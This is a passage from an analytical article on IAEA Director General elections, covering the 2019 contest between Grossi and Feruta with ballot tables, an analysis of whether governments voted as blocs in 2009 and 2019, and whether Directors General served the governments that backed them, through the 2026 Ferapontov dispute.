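This created a conflict of interest, because Feruta was responsible for reporting on governments whose votes he needed. Any incumbent seeking another term has the same conflict, as ElBaradei did in 2005, but an incumbent has already won the votes of two-thirds of the Board. Feruta, as acting director general, had not. On 11 September he met Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, in Vienna. According to Interfax's *Ryabkov, IAEA acting director general discuss upcoming elections of new director general*, they discussed both the agency's work and the election.

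Webb thought the acting post probably strengthened Feruta's candidacy. It may also have limited his campaign, because an acting head who campaigned openly would have risked looking as if he were using the office for himself. Grossi held news conferences, published a letter of priorities and had an official campaign video, while Feruta held no news conferences and by early September had not publicly confirmed that he was running.

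Feruta would also have stayed in charge if the Board had deadlocked, at least until a second round of nominations. No published account suggests that he or Romania wanted a deadlock. The Board could have avoided the problem by choosing an acting head who promised not to run for the post, but this would have meant passing over the official who knew Amano's work best.

The other leading candidates also had conflicts of interest. Grossi was due to preside over the 2020 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Global Memo pointed out that his consultations with governments about the conference would also give him chances to discuss his candidacy. He told *Arms Control Today* in August that he was continuing the preparations.

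### The other three candidates

Grossi, 58, had been Argentina's ambassador in Vienna since 2013. Before that he had worked at the agency as Amano's chief of cabinet and assistant director general for policy. He had sought the top post in 2015 with the support of Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Venezuela and three other Latin American governments. Argentina withdrew him, intending to nominate him again when Amano's third term ended in 2021. When the vacancy came early, Argentina announced his nomination on 2 August.

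Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, 55, headed the nuclear test ban organisation in Vienna. He told his staff on 4 September that he was running with the support of his country and region, according to Reuters' *Test-ban body chief enters race to lead U.N. nuclear watchdog*. In August he had angered Russia by revealing when and where several of its radiation monitoring stations had stopped transmitting after an explosion during a rocket engine test. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile.

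Slovakia nominated Marta Ziakova, 63, on 5 September, the last day for nominations. She had led its nuclear regulator since 2002 and chaired the Board in 2014 and 2015. She was the first woman to stand for the post. AFP's *Four candidates running to lead UN nuclear watchdog* (2019) quoted the Slovak foreign ministry as saying it was "high time for a woman to lead the organisation".

The two front-runners, Feruta and Grossi, had similar programmes. Webb and Kimball (2019) observed in *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA* that all four candidates promoted technical cooperation, but only Grossi stressed the need for internal reform. Feruta offered "continuity, credibility, impartiality and transparency". Grossi promised more open dialogue, which Reuters took as a reference to what some diplomats considered excessive secrecy under Amano. He called the change of leadership an "opportunity to recalibrate",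 which suggested modest reform.

### The ballots

The United States at first wanted the Board to choose in time for the General Conference to approve the appointment in mid-September. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, replied that a credible election was impossible by then because governments needed time to nominate and consider candidates. The Board settled on October. An earlier vote would have shortened Feruta's time as acting head and favoured Grossi, who had started first, but no source gives this as the American motive.

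By October, nearly a third of the Board's voters were new, though regional quotas had kept the balance between regions fairly steady. In September the General Conference had elected Estonia, Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Kuwait, Mongolia, Nigeria, Norway, Panama, Paraguay and Saudi Arabia to the Board. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Ulyanov welcoming them to the coming election.

| Date in 2019 | Vote | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Ziakova | Votes needed |
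|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | First straw poll | 15 | 14 | 4 | 0 | None |
| By 15 October | Second straw poll | 15 | 14 | 5 | Withdrawn | None |
| 21 October | First formal ballot | 15 | 14 | 5 | – | 23 |
| 21 October | First ballot between two | 16 | 17 | – | – | 22 |
| 28 October | Second ballot between two | 20 | 14 | – | – | 23 |
| 29 October | Third ballot between two | 24 | 10 | – | – | 23 |

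The IAEA published the candidates' totals after each vote but not the number of abstentions. Its notice of the second straw poll has no reliable date, but AFP's *Two in tight race to lead UN nuclear watchdog* (2019) reported the result on 15 October. A TASS report carried by the Kazakh news agency Kazinform (2019) dates the first formal voting to 21 October.

Ziakova withdrew after receiving no votes in the first straw poll. GDN Online's *Front runners neck and neck in race to become UN nuclear chief* reported that two countries abstained, according to diplomats, which explains why only 33 votes were cast. Zerbo was eliminated in the first formal ballot.

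In September a diplomat told AFP that a crowded field might favour Grossi, and the early votes slightly support this. Grossi led by one vote in all three counts that included Zerbo. Once Zerbo was out, Feruta led 17 to 16, according to the IAEA's notice of 21 October. That was Feruta's only lead, and it left him five votes short of the 22 he needed.

The Board then paused for a week while each camp tried to win over the other's supporters. On Friday 25 October, Ulyanov still described the two men as having almost equal support and predicted an "extremely tense" competition. On Monday, Grossi led 20 to 14. Murphy (2019), in *Argentina's Grossi takes lead in race to head U.N. atomic watchdog*, reported one abstention. Feruta had lost three votes in a week, and one more Governor had cast a valid vote. Together, these changes explain Grossi's four new votes if none of his earlier supporters left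 him.

Feruta still had two votes more than he needed to block Grossi, but the timetable now favored Grossi. If Tuesday's ballot was inconclusive, the Board planned to vote yes or no on the leading candidate on Wednesday. That candidate would almost certainly have been Grossi, and Feruta could have won only if the Board had first rejected him. Feruta's supporters could still have forced a new call for nominations. Ulyanov had explained in August that the Board would then repeat the whole process and try to finish by Christmas.

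On Tuesday four more votes moved from Feruta to Grossi, making the result 24 to 10. Grossi told reporters that the difference was "very comfortable", World Nuclear News reported, but he had only one vote more than the two-thirds majority he needed. If two of the four had stayed with Feruta, he would have fallen short.

Diplomats again reported one abstention, according to Eghtesad Online, an Iranian news site. Unlike the abstention of July 2009, it did not affect the result, because Grossi's 24 votes would have been enough for a two-thirds majority even if all 35 members had voted.

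Reports number the last ballot differently. Webb and Kimball call it the fourth round, which is correct if all formal ballots are counted. Norman (2019), in *U.N. Atomic Agency Picks New Leader Who Seeks to Strictly Monitor Iran*, writes that Grossi won in the third round against Feruta, counting only the ballots between the two men. Zappei (2019), in *Argentina's Grossi elected head of UN's nuclear watchdog*, calls it the "third official round", which could be the same count or a count of voting days, since the Board held two ballots on 21 October.

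### The United States and Iran

The agency's main political task in 2019 was to verify Iran's compliance with its 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers, under which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran responded in stages, exceeding the agreed limits on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019 and starting up advanced centrifuges on 7 September. Governments on both sides of the dispute relied on the agency's reports to establish what Iran had done.

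The United States never publicly endorsed anyone. It came closest in September, when Energy Secretary Rick Perry said that Grossi "sounds like a perfect candidate", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina's Grossi tops straw poll in race to head UN's nuclear watchdog* (2019). The only stronger evidence comes from unnamed diplomats, who told Reuters that Grossi had secured American and Brazilian support. Norman reported American backing as fact, while Zappei wrote only that people believed Grossi had it. He probably did, since this fits Perry's remark and no report contradicts it.

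Washington's reasons for preferring Grossi are harder to establish. The administration had pressed Amano to be more demanding. In August 2017 Nikki Haley, its ambassador to the UN, urged the agency to extend its inspections in Iran to military sites. In January 2019 Amano said attempts to "micro-manage" the agency's verification were extremely harmful. Feruta promised to continue Amano's work, whereas Grossi said his approach to Iran would be "very firm but very fair". An administration unhappy with Amano might well have chosen Grossi for that reason.

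But the evidence that the two men really differed over Iran is weak. Both praised the agency's safeguards work, and Global Memo reported that both wanted to preserve or restore the 2015 agreement. Diplomats told Murphy before the last votes that they expected no major changes under either man. One told Zappei that Grossi would "shake things up a little more", which may refer more to his way of working than to his policy. After the vote Grossi said he was "impermeable to pressure", according to The Jerusalem Post.

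### Latin America, Europe, Russia and Africa

Grossi's Latin American support is the best documented. Eight governments in the region had backed him in 2015, and officials from Cuba and Paraguay endorsed him in 2019. Paraguay joined the Board in time to vote. Brazil, which has nuclear power plants and some influence in the agency, was reportedly an early supporter. Latin America has five elected seats on the Board. The region could therefore have provided a good part of his first 15 votes, but he must also have had support from elsewhere.

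The European Union did not agree on one candidate before nominations closed. Slovakia put forward Ziakova three weeks after Romania had reportedly nominated Feruta. Ziakova received no votes in the straw poll, but the EU members on the Board could have split between Feruta and Grossi in any proportion. No report identifies any government that supported Feruta, so it is unclear how many of his 14 early votes were European.

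Russia did not publicly commit to a candidate. Argentina asked for its endorsement, and Grossi met Ryabkov in Moscow on 10 September, according to TASS's *Russian diplomat meets with Argentinian candidate for IAEA top job*. Ryabkov met Feruta in Vienna the next day. Ulyanov called all four candidates "experienced professionals". Russia had a clear grievance only against Zerbo, and once he was out of the race it may have been content with either finalist. None of the diplomats quoted in these reports revealed how Russia or China voted.

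Zerbo's supporters are almost as hard to trace. He told AFP that other African countries were behind him. Africa has four elected seats and at least one designated member, so his five votes could all have been African, but the Board's ballots are secret and this cannot be confirmed. When he was eliminated on 21 October, Feruta gained three votes, Grossi gained one, and the number of valid votes fell by one. The simplest reading is that Zerbo's five supporters split this way, although other Governors may have changed sides in the same ballot. Some of Zerbo's former supporters could have moved to Grossi during the following week.

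The speeches at the General Conference's special session on 2 December do not settle these questions. The IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2020) shows speakers for every large caucus congratulating Grossi. The African Group welcomed his plan to expand technical cooperation. The Latin American, African and Arab groups also thanked Feruta for his work as acting head, while the recorded EU statement does not mention him. But delegates spoke after the result was known, so their thanks and congratulations are poor evidence of earlier votes.

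### Why the Board did not deadlock as in 2009

No candidate started the 2019 contest near a majority. Grossi started with 15 votes and won in the fourth formal ballot. In 2009, Amano had started only three votes short of two-thirds, yet he needed a second attempt.

He could do this partly because he did not fit the 2009 division between Western governments and developing countries. He came from a Group of 77 country and could also win Western votes, a combination American diplomats had thought might ease that division. In December, Egypt's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called him "a member of the Group". Brazil had voted for Minty, but ten years later diplomats named both Brazil and the United States as Grossi supporters.

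Feruta's voters also had less reason to hold out than Minty's voters, who had distrusted Amano's closeness to Washington. Feruta was a European who, like Grossi, had worked for Amano. A government that preferred Feruta's quieter manner could accept Grossi without giving up much on Iran, technical cooperation or the agency's role. This would explain why Feruta lost his blocking minority in a single day, while Minty had kept his through repeated ballots in March and July 2009.

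American restraint may also have helped Grossi. In 2005 the United States had campaigned openly against ElBaradei, which made support for him a test of independence from Washington. In 2019 it stayed quiet in public, while Argentina and Grossi campaigned openly. The effect of this restraint is uncertain because governments on the Board knew about the American preference anyway.

Feruta, whom the Board had just turned down, remained acting head for five weeks until Grossi took office on 3 December. In November, Feruta told the UN General Assembly in his *Acting Director General's Statement to the 74th Regular Session* that the Board had appointed Grossi. Nobody reported any difficulty over the handover.

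### Grossi's second term

No one challenged Grossi for a second term. The Board reappointed him by acclamation on 10 March 2023, according to Šrámek's *Statement by the Chair of the Board of Governors* (2023). Diplomats said no country had expressed opposition at the closed meeting, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board backs Grossi's appointment to second four-year term* (2023). The EU welcomed the early agreement, reached almost nine months before his first term ended, as a source of continuity "during these challenging times" (EEAS, *EU Statement at IAEA Board of Governors*, 2023).

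The General Conference approved Grossi's reappointment on 25 September 2023. His term runs until 2 December 2027, according to the IAEA's resolution. Under the 1991 timetable, the call for nominations for the next term falls in September 2026. Grossi is now also a nominee for UN Secretary-General.

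## Did governments vote as blocs?

In 2009 governments voted partly along bloc lines, but neither bloc could decide the result alone. The G77 held 17 of the Board's 35 seats, and at least five of its members must have voted for Amano in July. American diplomats' private estimates suggest that Western governments were more united than developing countries. Grossi also won in 2019 with votes from both sides.

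### The common account of 2009

News reports in 2009 described a contest between the industrialised North and the developing South. After the March deadlock, *Vote impasse reopens race to head U.N. atom watchdog*, a Reuters report in International Business Times, said the votes had split "largely along rich and poor nation lines". Digges (2009), writing for the environmental group Bellona, described the same deep division. In July, The Himalayan Times' *IAEA picks Jap envoy as new head* (2009) called Amano the Western states' candidate and Minty the perceived favourite of developing countries.

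A senior diplomat quoted by China Daily (2009) in June described a "complete North-South split". The same diplomat complained that the race looked "more like an auction than an election" and that powerful countries wanted to install a puppet. The claims of a split and an auction are hard to reconcile, because bidding for votes would be pointless if every government were already committed to its bloc.

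### The Board of 2008–09

The IAEA's *Board of Governors Elects New Officers* (2008) lists the 35 governments that voted in 2009. IRI, an Argentine research institute, includes 17 of them in its *Member States of the Group of 77*, an undated list that still uses the name Libya dropped in 2011. The 17 include China, although the group's statements usually name it separately, as "the Group of 77 and China". Mexico is not on IRI's list.

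The table groups the Board's members by region. Its last column shows the 12 governments that American diplomats believed had blocked Amano in March, according to an April cable from the US Mission in Vienna.

| Region | Board members | In the G77 | Believed to have blocked Amano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 5 | Algeria, Egypt, South Africa |
| Latin America | 6 | 5 | Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Mexico |
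| Middle East and South Asia | 4 | 4 | India |
| Far East, South East Asia and the Pacific | 6 | 3 | China, Malaysia, Philippines |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 0 | Russia |
| Western Europe | 8 | 0 | None |
| North America | 2 | 0 | None |
| Total | 35 | 17 | 12 |

The membership figures show that G77 members did not all vote for Minty. If they had, he would have received at least 17 votes, but his best result was 15. Nobody abstained that day, so at least two G77 members voted for Amano.

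In July Amano won with 23 votes. Even if all 18 governments outside the G77 voted for him, at least five G77 members must have done so too. This minimum would change under a different definition of a developing country, and it would be higher if governments outside the G77 opposed him, as the Americans believed some did.

| Assumption about the July vote | Most votes Amano could get from other countries | Fewest developing countries among his 23 |
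|---|---|---|
| Developing countries are the G77 without China | 19 | 4 |
| Developing countries are the G77 with China | 18 | 5 |
| Developing countries are the G77 with China, plus Mexico | 17 | 6 |
| G77 with China; Russia and Spain opposed Amano | 16 | 7 |
| G77 with China; Russia, Spain and Mexico opposed Amano | 15 | 8 |

The vote totals cannot show whether the North split too. All of Minty's votes could have come from the G77, so only diplomats' accounts indicate that any government outside it supported him.

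The European Union did not vote together either. It had eight members on the Board, and the three candidates who entered after March all came from EU countries. Those three won only four votes between them in the June straw poll, so at least four EU governments preferred Amano or Minty. On 2 July Echávarri received five votes, so at least three EU governments voted against the only European left. Poncelet and Petrič received no votes, perhaps partly because their countries, Belgium and Slovenia, had no seats on the Board.

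### Governments that accepted both men

On 27 March the Board held a yes-or-no ballot on each candidate. Amano received 22 yes votes and Minty 15, a total of 37 from 35 members, so at least two governments voted yes on both men.

The true number could be higher. All 15 governments that accepted Minty could also have accepted Amano, but then the 12 that voted against Amano would have rejected Minty too, which is hard to believe.

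The minimum of two fits the previous day's last round, when Amano had 20 votes and Minty 15. If nobody's preference changed overnight, all 15 of Minty's supporters voted yes to him. Twelve of them voted no on Amano, one abstained and two voted yes, which raised his total from 20 to 22. Other combinations of votes would give the same figures, but this one requires the fewest changes.

Ghana, which the Americans thought had changed sides overnight, may have been one of the two. If so, it could have preferred Minty and still found Amano acceptable. The totals do not show whether either government belonged to the G77, but they do show that some members did not consider the other side's candidate unacceptable.

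### How far can diplomats' accounts be trusted?

Apart from Canada and the candidates' own countries, few governments publicly declared their positions. In April, Brazil, Ecuador, Lithuania, Mexico, the Philippines and Uruguay declined to tell the Americans whom they would support until nominations closed. Most other information about individual votes comes from private conversations.

The American list of 12 opponents contains ten G77 members, plus Russia and Mexico. That leaves seven G77 members who would have supported Amano: Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Ecuador, Ghana, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Uruguay. The April cable names only Afghanistan, Ecuador, Ghana and Iraq, but its estimate of "seven or eight" supporters among developing countries is consistent with this count.

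If the list is right, 10 of the 17 G77 members opposed Amano, while 16 of the 18 other governments supported him. A guess that every G77 member would oppose him and every other government would support him would have been correct for 26 of the 35 votes. G77 membership was a fairly good guide to how a government voted, though much better for the North than for the South.

The cables deserve some trust because the Americans wrote them for colleagues who needed an accurate count, and had little reason to exaggerate the opposition to their own candidate. But the Americans depended on what other governments told them, and several governments seem to have made promises to both sides.

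The American estimates also leave some votes unclear. The April cable names 12 opponents and then adds "possibly the UK", apparently a thirteenth name for 12 votes. It lists India among Minty's most reliable supporters, yet the US Mission in Vienna suspected in July that India had kept a commitment to help Amano in the last ballot. The Americans put Malaysia in Minty's camp, while Japan suspected it of breaking a promise to Amano. Saudi Arabia was undecided in March and seemed to support Amano in April, but in July Japan suspected that it had also broken a promise to him.

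Even an honest promise from a capital did not guarantee its Governor's vote. The US Mission in Vienna reported that Amano told the Americans he did not know whether the two unidentified governments that had voted for Minty had made that decision at home or their Governors had made it in Vienna.

Governments can also switch sides without changing the totals. Amano led Minty by 23 to 12 in one ballot in March and four in July. The Americans believed that Spain voted for Minty in July, but had not listed it among his supporters in March. If they were right both times, at least one of his March supporters must have moved to Amano, because Minty still had only 12 votes.

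A government's account of its own vote is the best evidence available, especially after the result, when it has less to gain by lying. Brazil's admission that it voted for Minty is therefore more reliable than the American guess about the Philippines. The mission's guesses about who broke a promise are the weakest evidence, because they require knowing both what a government promised and how it voted.

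### Other reasons for a vote

Group loyalty did influence some governments, including Argentina in March. After the vote, a Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that the developing countries' solidarity had been "somewhat stronger than expected". But Argentina probably abstained in July, which suggests that its loyalty was limited.

A government could have voted for Minty because it shared his priorities for the agency or because it followed the G77, and these motives are difficult to separate. Russia is a more useful case, because it had nuclear weapons and did not belong to the group. The Americans nevertheless thought it had voted for Minty in March, and Japan still did not know why in April.

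The dispute over Iran also divided the Board. The US Mission in Vienna reported that Switzerland raised the growing North-South confrontation over Iran's programme at Amano's January meeting with the Western caucus. In March Egypt claimed that the Board was divided on every issue. According to the mission, Minty replied that the Director General could encourage dialogue but could not make such differences disappear.

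Favours between governments, such as Japanese aid, better explain why some developing countries broke with their caucus to support Amano. Japan also asked the United States to lobby Afghanistan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, presumably because Washington had more influence there. Ecuador's president personally decided to support Amano. These cases show that governments considered their own relationships as well as their caucus, though they don't prove that anyone traded a vote for money.

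Regional rotation seems to have mattered less. Amano would be the first Asian Director General and Minty the second African in a row, but governments do not appear to have voted by region. The Americans believed that China, Malaysia and the Philippines had opposed Amano, and that some African governments had supported him.

The candidates' performances seem to have had little influence. The Americans doubted that either man's speech to the Board, or Amano's appearance before the Western caucus, had won anyone over.

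Some governments may simply have wanted the contest to end. The US Mission in Vienna reported that, after the March failure, Board members worried that the search for a successor would delay decisions on Iran and the budget. A wish to end the contest could explain the votes for both men in March and the abstention that elected Amano in July. But it changed few votes, since only one of Minty's 12 supporters gave way in July.

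The North–South divide therefore fits the general voting pattern in 2009, but it did not decide the result. If the American list is accurate, G77 members cast only ten of the 12 votes that blocked Amano in March, and he would have won 25 to 10 had Russia and Mexico voted for him. In July he could not have won without votes from developing countries.

### The 2019 contest

The IAEA (2019) also published the membership of the Board that chose Grossi. Nineteen of its 35 members appear on the same G77 list. Azerbaijan does not, but counting it as a G77 member would raise the total to 20.

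The first formal ballot looks like a bloc vote. Grossi and Zerbo, the two candidates from developing countries, together received 20 votes, and Feruta received 14. These totals almost match the sizes of the two groups on the Board.

The next ballot shows why such a match can mislead. Once Zerbo was out, Feruta's total rose to 17, one more than the number of Board members outside the G77. At least one G77 government therefore voted for a Romanian over an Argentine from its own group, or at least two if Azerbaijan counts as a G77 member.

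Grossi's final total of 24 votes included at least eight from G77 members and at least five from non-members, or at least nine and four if Azerbaijan counts as a member. This fits the reports that both Brazil and the United States supported him.

Regional loyalty could have played some part. Latin America's six Board members would have provided a quarter of Grossi's final total if they all supported him. Nine EU governments had seats, but nothing shows how many were among the ten that stayed with Feruta.

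Of the four candidates' home countries (Argentina, Romania, Burkina Faso and Slovakia), only Argentina had a vote. If it voted for Grossi, as it surely did, its vote accounted for his whole lead when he was ahead of Feruta by 15 to 14.

Neither the G77 nor the governments outside it can have voted as a bloc in the final ballot of 2019. The early ballots may have divided more along group lines, but no leaked cables show how each government voted.

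### The contests of 1981 and 2005

The G77 negotiated as a bloc in 1981 but did not vote as one. At least eight of its 18 members on the Board supported neither of the group's candidates in the first formal ballot. The proven defection in July 2009 was smaller, at five of 17. Western unity is harder to judge because the vote totals do not show how the OECD governments voted.

The Board held no ballot in 2005, so there are no vote totals to show whether governments voted as blocs. The G77 publicly united behind ElBaradei, but this required little sacrifice from its members, since he had no opponent and none of them had to give up a candidate of its own. Western governments did not act as a bloc, because America's closest allies refused to help remove him.

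### Research on how international organisations choose leaders

Research on other organisations also suggests that a country's wealth and diplomatic effort matter alongside its allies. Paul Novosad and Eric Werker's *Who Runs the International System?* (2019) examined the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over about sixty years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most overrepresented. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all helped to predict which countries got senior posts.

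These findings fit the 36 years in which two Swedes ran the IAEA. They are weaker evidence about its ballots, because the Secretary-General appoints most senior UN officials without a vote by a board of governments. A rich country with many embassies may also win posts through lobbying like Japan's in 2009, rather than through belonging to a bloc.

Miles Kahler's *Leadership Selection in the Major Multilaterals* (2001) uses case studies of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's 1999 contest most resembles those at the IAEA. The United States favoured Mike Moore of New Zealand and Japan favoured Supachai Panitchpakdi of Thailand, so the rich countries were divided there too.

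## Did the winners serve their backers?

None of the last three Directors General reliably did what his supporters wanted. The United States supported Mohamed ElBaradei in 1997, and six years later he contradicted its case for invading Iraq. Yukiya Amano assured American diplomats in 2009 that he agreed with them on every key decision, and he soon took a harder line on Iran. But he did not follow the United States when it turned against the 2015 nuclear deal. Rafael Grossi probably had American support too, but in 2026, while he was running for UN Secretary-General, his critics worried more about what he might do for Russia.

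Governments would gain little by fighting over the post if every winner acted the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that support on the Board and the UN Security Council for enforcement depends partly on the Director General's reports. Favours to supporters are therefore most likely to appear in the wording of those reports and in the choice of deputies.

### ElBaradei after 1997

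The Clinton administration supported ElBaradei in 1997, but this gave the United States no leverage over him in 2003, when his findings on Iraq undercut its case for war. By then President Bush was in office, and his administration wanted different things from ElBaradei.

Washington then tried to remove ElBaradei. AFP's *US, Australia schemed against IAEA chief* (2011) described a leaked State Department cable from February 2005 about a lunch between Australian officials and an American envoy. AFP wrote that both governments found ElBaradei's response to Iran "unhelpful" and had schemed to block his third term. Yet Australia's foreign minister had refused to stand against him, and Australia had reportedly urged Washington to support him. Australia may have changed its mind or told different governments different things.

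ElBaradei owed his third term more to the G77 than to the United States, and his critics thought he was soft on Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *ElBaradei leaves nuclear watchdog with legacy of honesty, Iran leniency* noted that Iran had gone from no centrifuges to 8,000 in recent years. This is weak evidence of leniency, because inspectors can report centrifuges but cannot stop a government from installing them. He had also taken his position on Iran before the G77 campaigned for him. In February 2005, two months before the G77 asked the Board to reappoint him, he reported that Egypt, which was both his own country and a G77 member, had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and experiments.

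### What Amano told the Americans

The best evidence of a winner promising to help his supporters comes from three cables the US Mission in Vienna sent in 2009. The Guardian reported on them in late 2010, after WikiLeaks obtained them.

The first, the US Mission in Vienna's *New nuclear chief a 'once-a-decade' chance to shake up UN bureaucracy* (2009; the Guardian's title), dates from 7 July, five days after Amano's victory. The mission's diplomats expected Amano to apply "less of a political filter" to safeguards investigations than ElBaradei had. They thought decisions on Iran and Syria might then rest in practice with Olli Heinonen, head of the safeguards department, with whom they worked well.

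Two days later Amano explained his view of Iran over lunch with the Americans. He said the agency was one of the two parties to Iran's safeguards agreement and could not also act as an intermediary without a conflict of interest. He wanted to be neither "tough" nor "soft". The US Mission in Vienna reported a "very high degree of convergence" between his priorities and its own.

The most quoted passage comes from *IAEA* (2009), a US Mission in Vienna cable of 16 October. According to the cable, Amano told the American ambassador, Glyn Davies, that he would have to make concessions to the G77, which rightly required him to be fair-minded and independent, but that he was "solidly in the ...", from senior appointments to Iran. He also cited his own election as proof that the United States could do anything if it was determined.

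A critic in the New Statesman (2011) took the cable as proof that Amano was less independent than ElBaradei. However, the phrase about the American court is the embassy's summary and may not be Amano's wording. Diplomats also like to report that they have influence. John Large, a nuclear expert quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran*, suspected that Amano might have told France, Britain, Germany, Russia and China much the same thing.

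Amano adjusted his message to his audience. In public, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he called the agency a "dual objective organization" that both promoted nuclear energy and checked on it. But he told the Americans that he preferred two aims to the usual three "pillars" because more pillars would dilute non-proliferation. Soon after his appointment, he told reporters there was no evidence that Iran was seeking a nuclear weapons capability. Israel's ambassador told the Americans that he gave the remark no weight, because Amano had to persuade his former opponents that he was impartial.

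His plans for the six deputies show more clearly which governments stood to gain.

| Department | Amano's plan in 2009 | Government or group that gained |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Keep David Waller, an American | United States |
| Safeguards | Keep Heinonen, a Finn | United States, which wanted him to stay |
| Nuclear Energy | Replace a Russian with another Russian | Russia |
| Safety and Security | Replace a Japanese with someone "from a reliable country" | Probably a Western government |
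| Technical Cooperation; Nuclear Sciences and Applications | Choose at least one deputy from a developing country | G77 |

The United States benefited from these plans, but for the two posts it cared about most, Amano proposed only to keep the incumbents. He also planned to let Russia keep its post, although the Americans believed it had voted for Abdul Samad Minty. He told them that Russia insisted on having the post. Established claims to posts seem to have counted for more than votes in the election.

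Amano's plans for his office look more like a favour to the Americans. He told them that Tariq Rauf, who worked on verification policy, "was out", and that he wanted someone closer to his thinking. The embassy wholly agreed. Rauf later wrote the critical account of the Board's voting procedure, and this history is relevant when weighing it.

On the budget, Amano went against two of his supporters. Japan had wanted a freeze, and France, one of the three governments he credited with his victory, was also resisting an increase. Once chosen, he supported an increase of five or six per cent and agreed to urge France and Germany to be flexible. He did so at an American diplomat's suggestion, so this shows independence from Japan and France but not from the United States.

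### Amano's reports on Iran

Amano's first report on Iran came out in February 2010, less than three months after he took office. According to the Iran Times, the tone changed markedly. The report put far more emphasis on Iran's failures to cooperate, left out ElBaradei's usual praise for Iran's routine cooperation, and covered possible military work at length.

Heinonen was still running the safeguards department, so new staff cannot explain the change. Amano had told the White House in September that he had asked Heinonen whether the agency should write its Iran and Syria reports differently. But Iran's programme had also changed. In September 2009 Iran had disclosed a second enrichment plant, near Qom, and in February 2010 it began enriching uranium to almost 20 per cent. ElBaradei might also have written a harsher report by then, though probably not in the same terms.

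Iran and its allies among developing countries complained that the new wording was skewed. Some also attacked Amano's "hands-off approach to Israel", according to *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy* (Hibbs, 2010). Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path* attributed his election to "overwhelming support from industrialised states", although he had also needed votes from the G77. When reporters asked him about the cables in December 2010, he would not discuss them but said his reports were "based on facts", Fox News reported.

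In November 2011 Amano published a long annex on the evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. It described a structured programme that had run until the end of 2003, and some work that might have continued afterwards. Member states' intelligence services supplied much of the material. Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who had worked for the agency, warned against relying on "recycled, discredited data" and possible forgeries, as governments had done before the Iraq war. Kelley himself suspected that Iran might still have a weapons programme.

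The annex's defenders could point out that more than ten governments had supplied information for it, and that the agency had compared this information with its inspectors' own findings. Ten days after the agency issued the annex, the Board voted 32 to 2, with one abstention, for a resolution expressing deep concern. Russia and China, which the Americans believed had supported Minty, voted for it.

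Large doubted that a Director General could slant inspections, because so many people scrutinise them. He was probably right about the routine work of measuring uranium and checking cameras, where the agency collects its own data. His argument is less convincing for the 2011 annex, because the agency had to judge documents that outsiders could not examine, and the decision to publish was Amano's.

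### The nuclear deal of 2015

On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six powers concluded their nuclear agreement, Amano signed a separate plan with Iran to settle the questions raised in 2011. In his final assessment that December, he kept the main conclusion of 2011, that Iran had made a coordinated effort at weapons work before the end of 2003, and found no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board then closed the investigation.

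Some American and Israeli opponents of the 2015 deal thought Amano had let Iran off lightly. The Obama administration had wanted pressure on Iran in 2011 and a settlement in 2015, so Amano's conduct suited it both times. This fits the claim that he served Washington, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that Iran had answered some of the agency's questions and the 2011 and 2015 findings did not conflict.

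American policy changed again in 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the deal. Amano continued to report that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, although this undercut the American case for new sanctions. In January 2019, during his third term, he objected publicly to attempts to "micro-manage" his inspectors. If he had been following American instructions, his reports should have changed with the American position. He seems instead to have held a fairly stable view of the job, which the United States liked much more in 2009 than in 2019.

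### Grossi and the attacks on Iran

Iran accused Grossi of preparing the way for the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. The timing helps explain the charge. On 31 May Grossi reported that Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites and held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day.

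Grossi answered that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and that governments decide on military action for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had admitted this too late. But the agency had already stated in its 31 May report that it had no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared and structured programme of that kind. The Board had also helped set the report's timing by asking Grossi in November 2024 for a comprehensive report by the spring.

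Grossi's conduct after the attacks also counts against the idea that he was working for Washington. Trump claimed that American bombs had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants, but within days Grossi said publicly that Iran could be enriching uranium again in a matter of months.

Iran could more fairly complain about emphasis. Grossi repeatedly said that he could not confirm the programme was peaceful. This was accurate, but a listener could easily take it to mean that Iran was building a bomb. ElBaradei had faced the opposite complaint twenty years earlier.

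### The Ferapontov dispute

The dispute of November 2026 was over Grossi's proposal to make Alexei Ferapontov, a Russian regulator, head of the Department of Nuclear Energy. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov over the Zaporizhzhia plant. Grossi might need Russia's support in the future because Russia, like the other four permanent members of the Security Council, could veto his candidacy for UN Secretary-General.

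Ukraine's foreign ministry tied its protest to Grossi's campaign. UNN's *Grossi wants to appoint a Russian official to a senior position* quoted the ministry's demand that he remove any grounds for doubting that the agency made its appointments independently. Greenpeace wrote to the Board's members about Russia's "possible leverage" over him, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine protests IAEA chief's plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official as deputy*.

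Grossi continued to call the appointment a staffing matter. In a BBC interview published on 27 November, he denied that he was rewarding a country and pointed out that another Russian had held the post without a similar outcry. UA.News' *Grossi called the appointment of Russian Ferapontov to the IAEA leadership* reported that he also acknowledged the concerns raised by the war. But his comparison with the previous Russian did not answer Ukraine's main objection. Its foreign minister had said the issue was Ferapontov's responsibility for the occupation, not his nationality.

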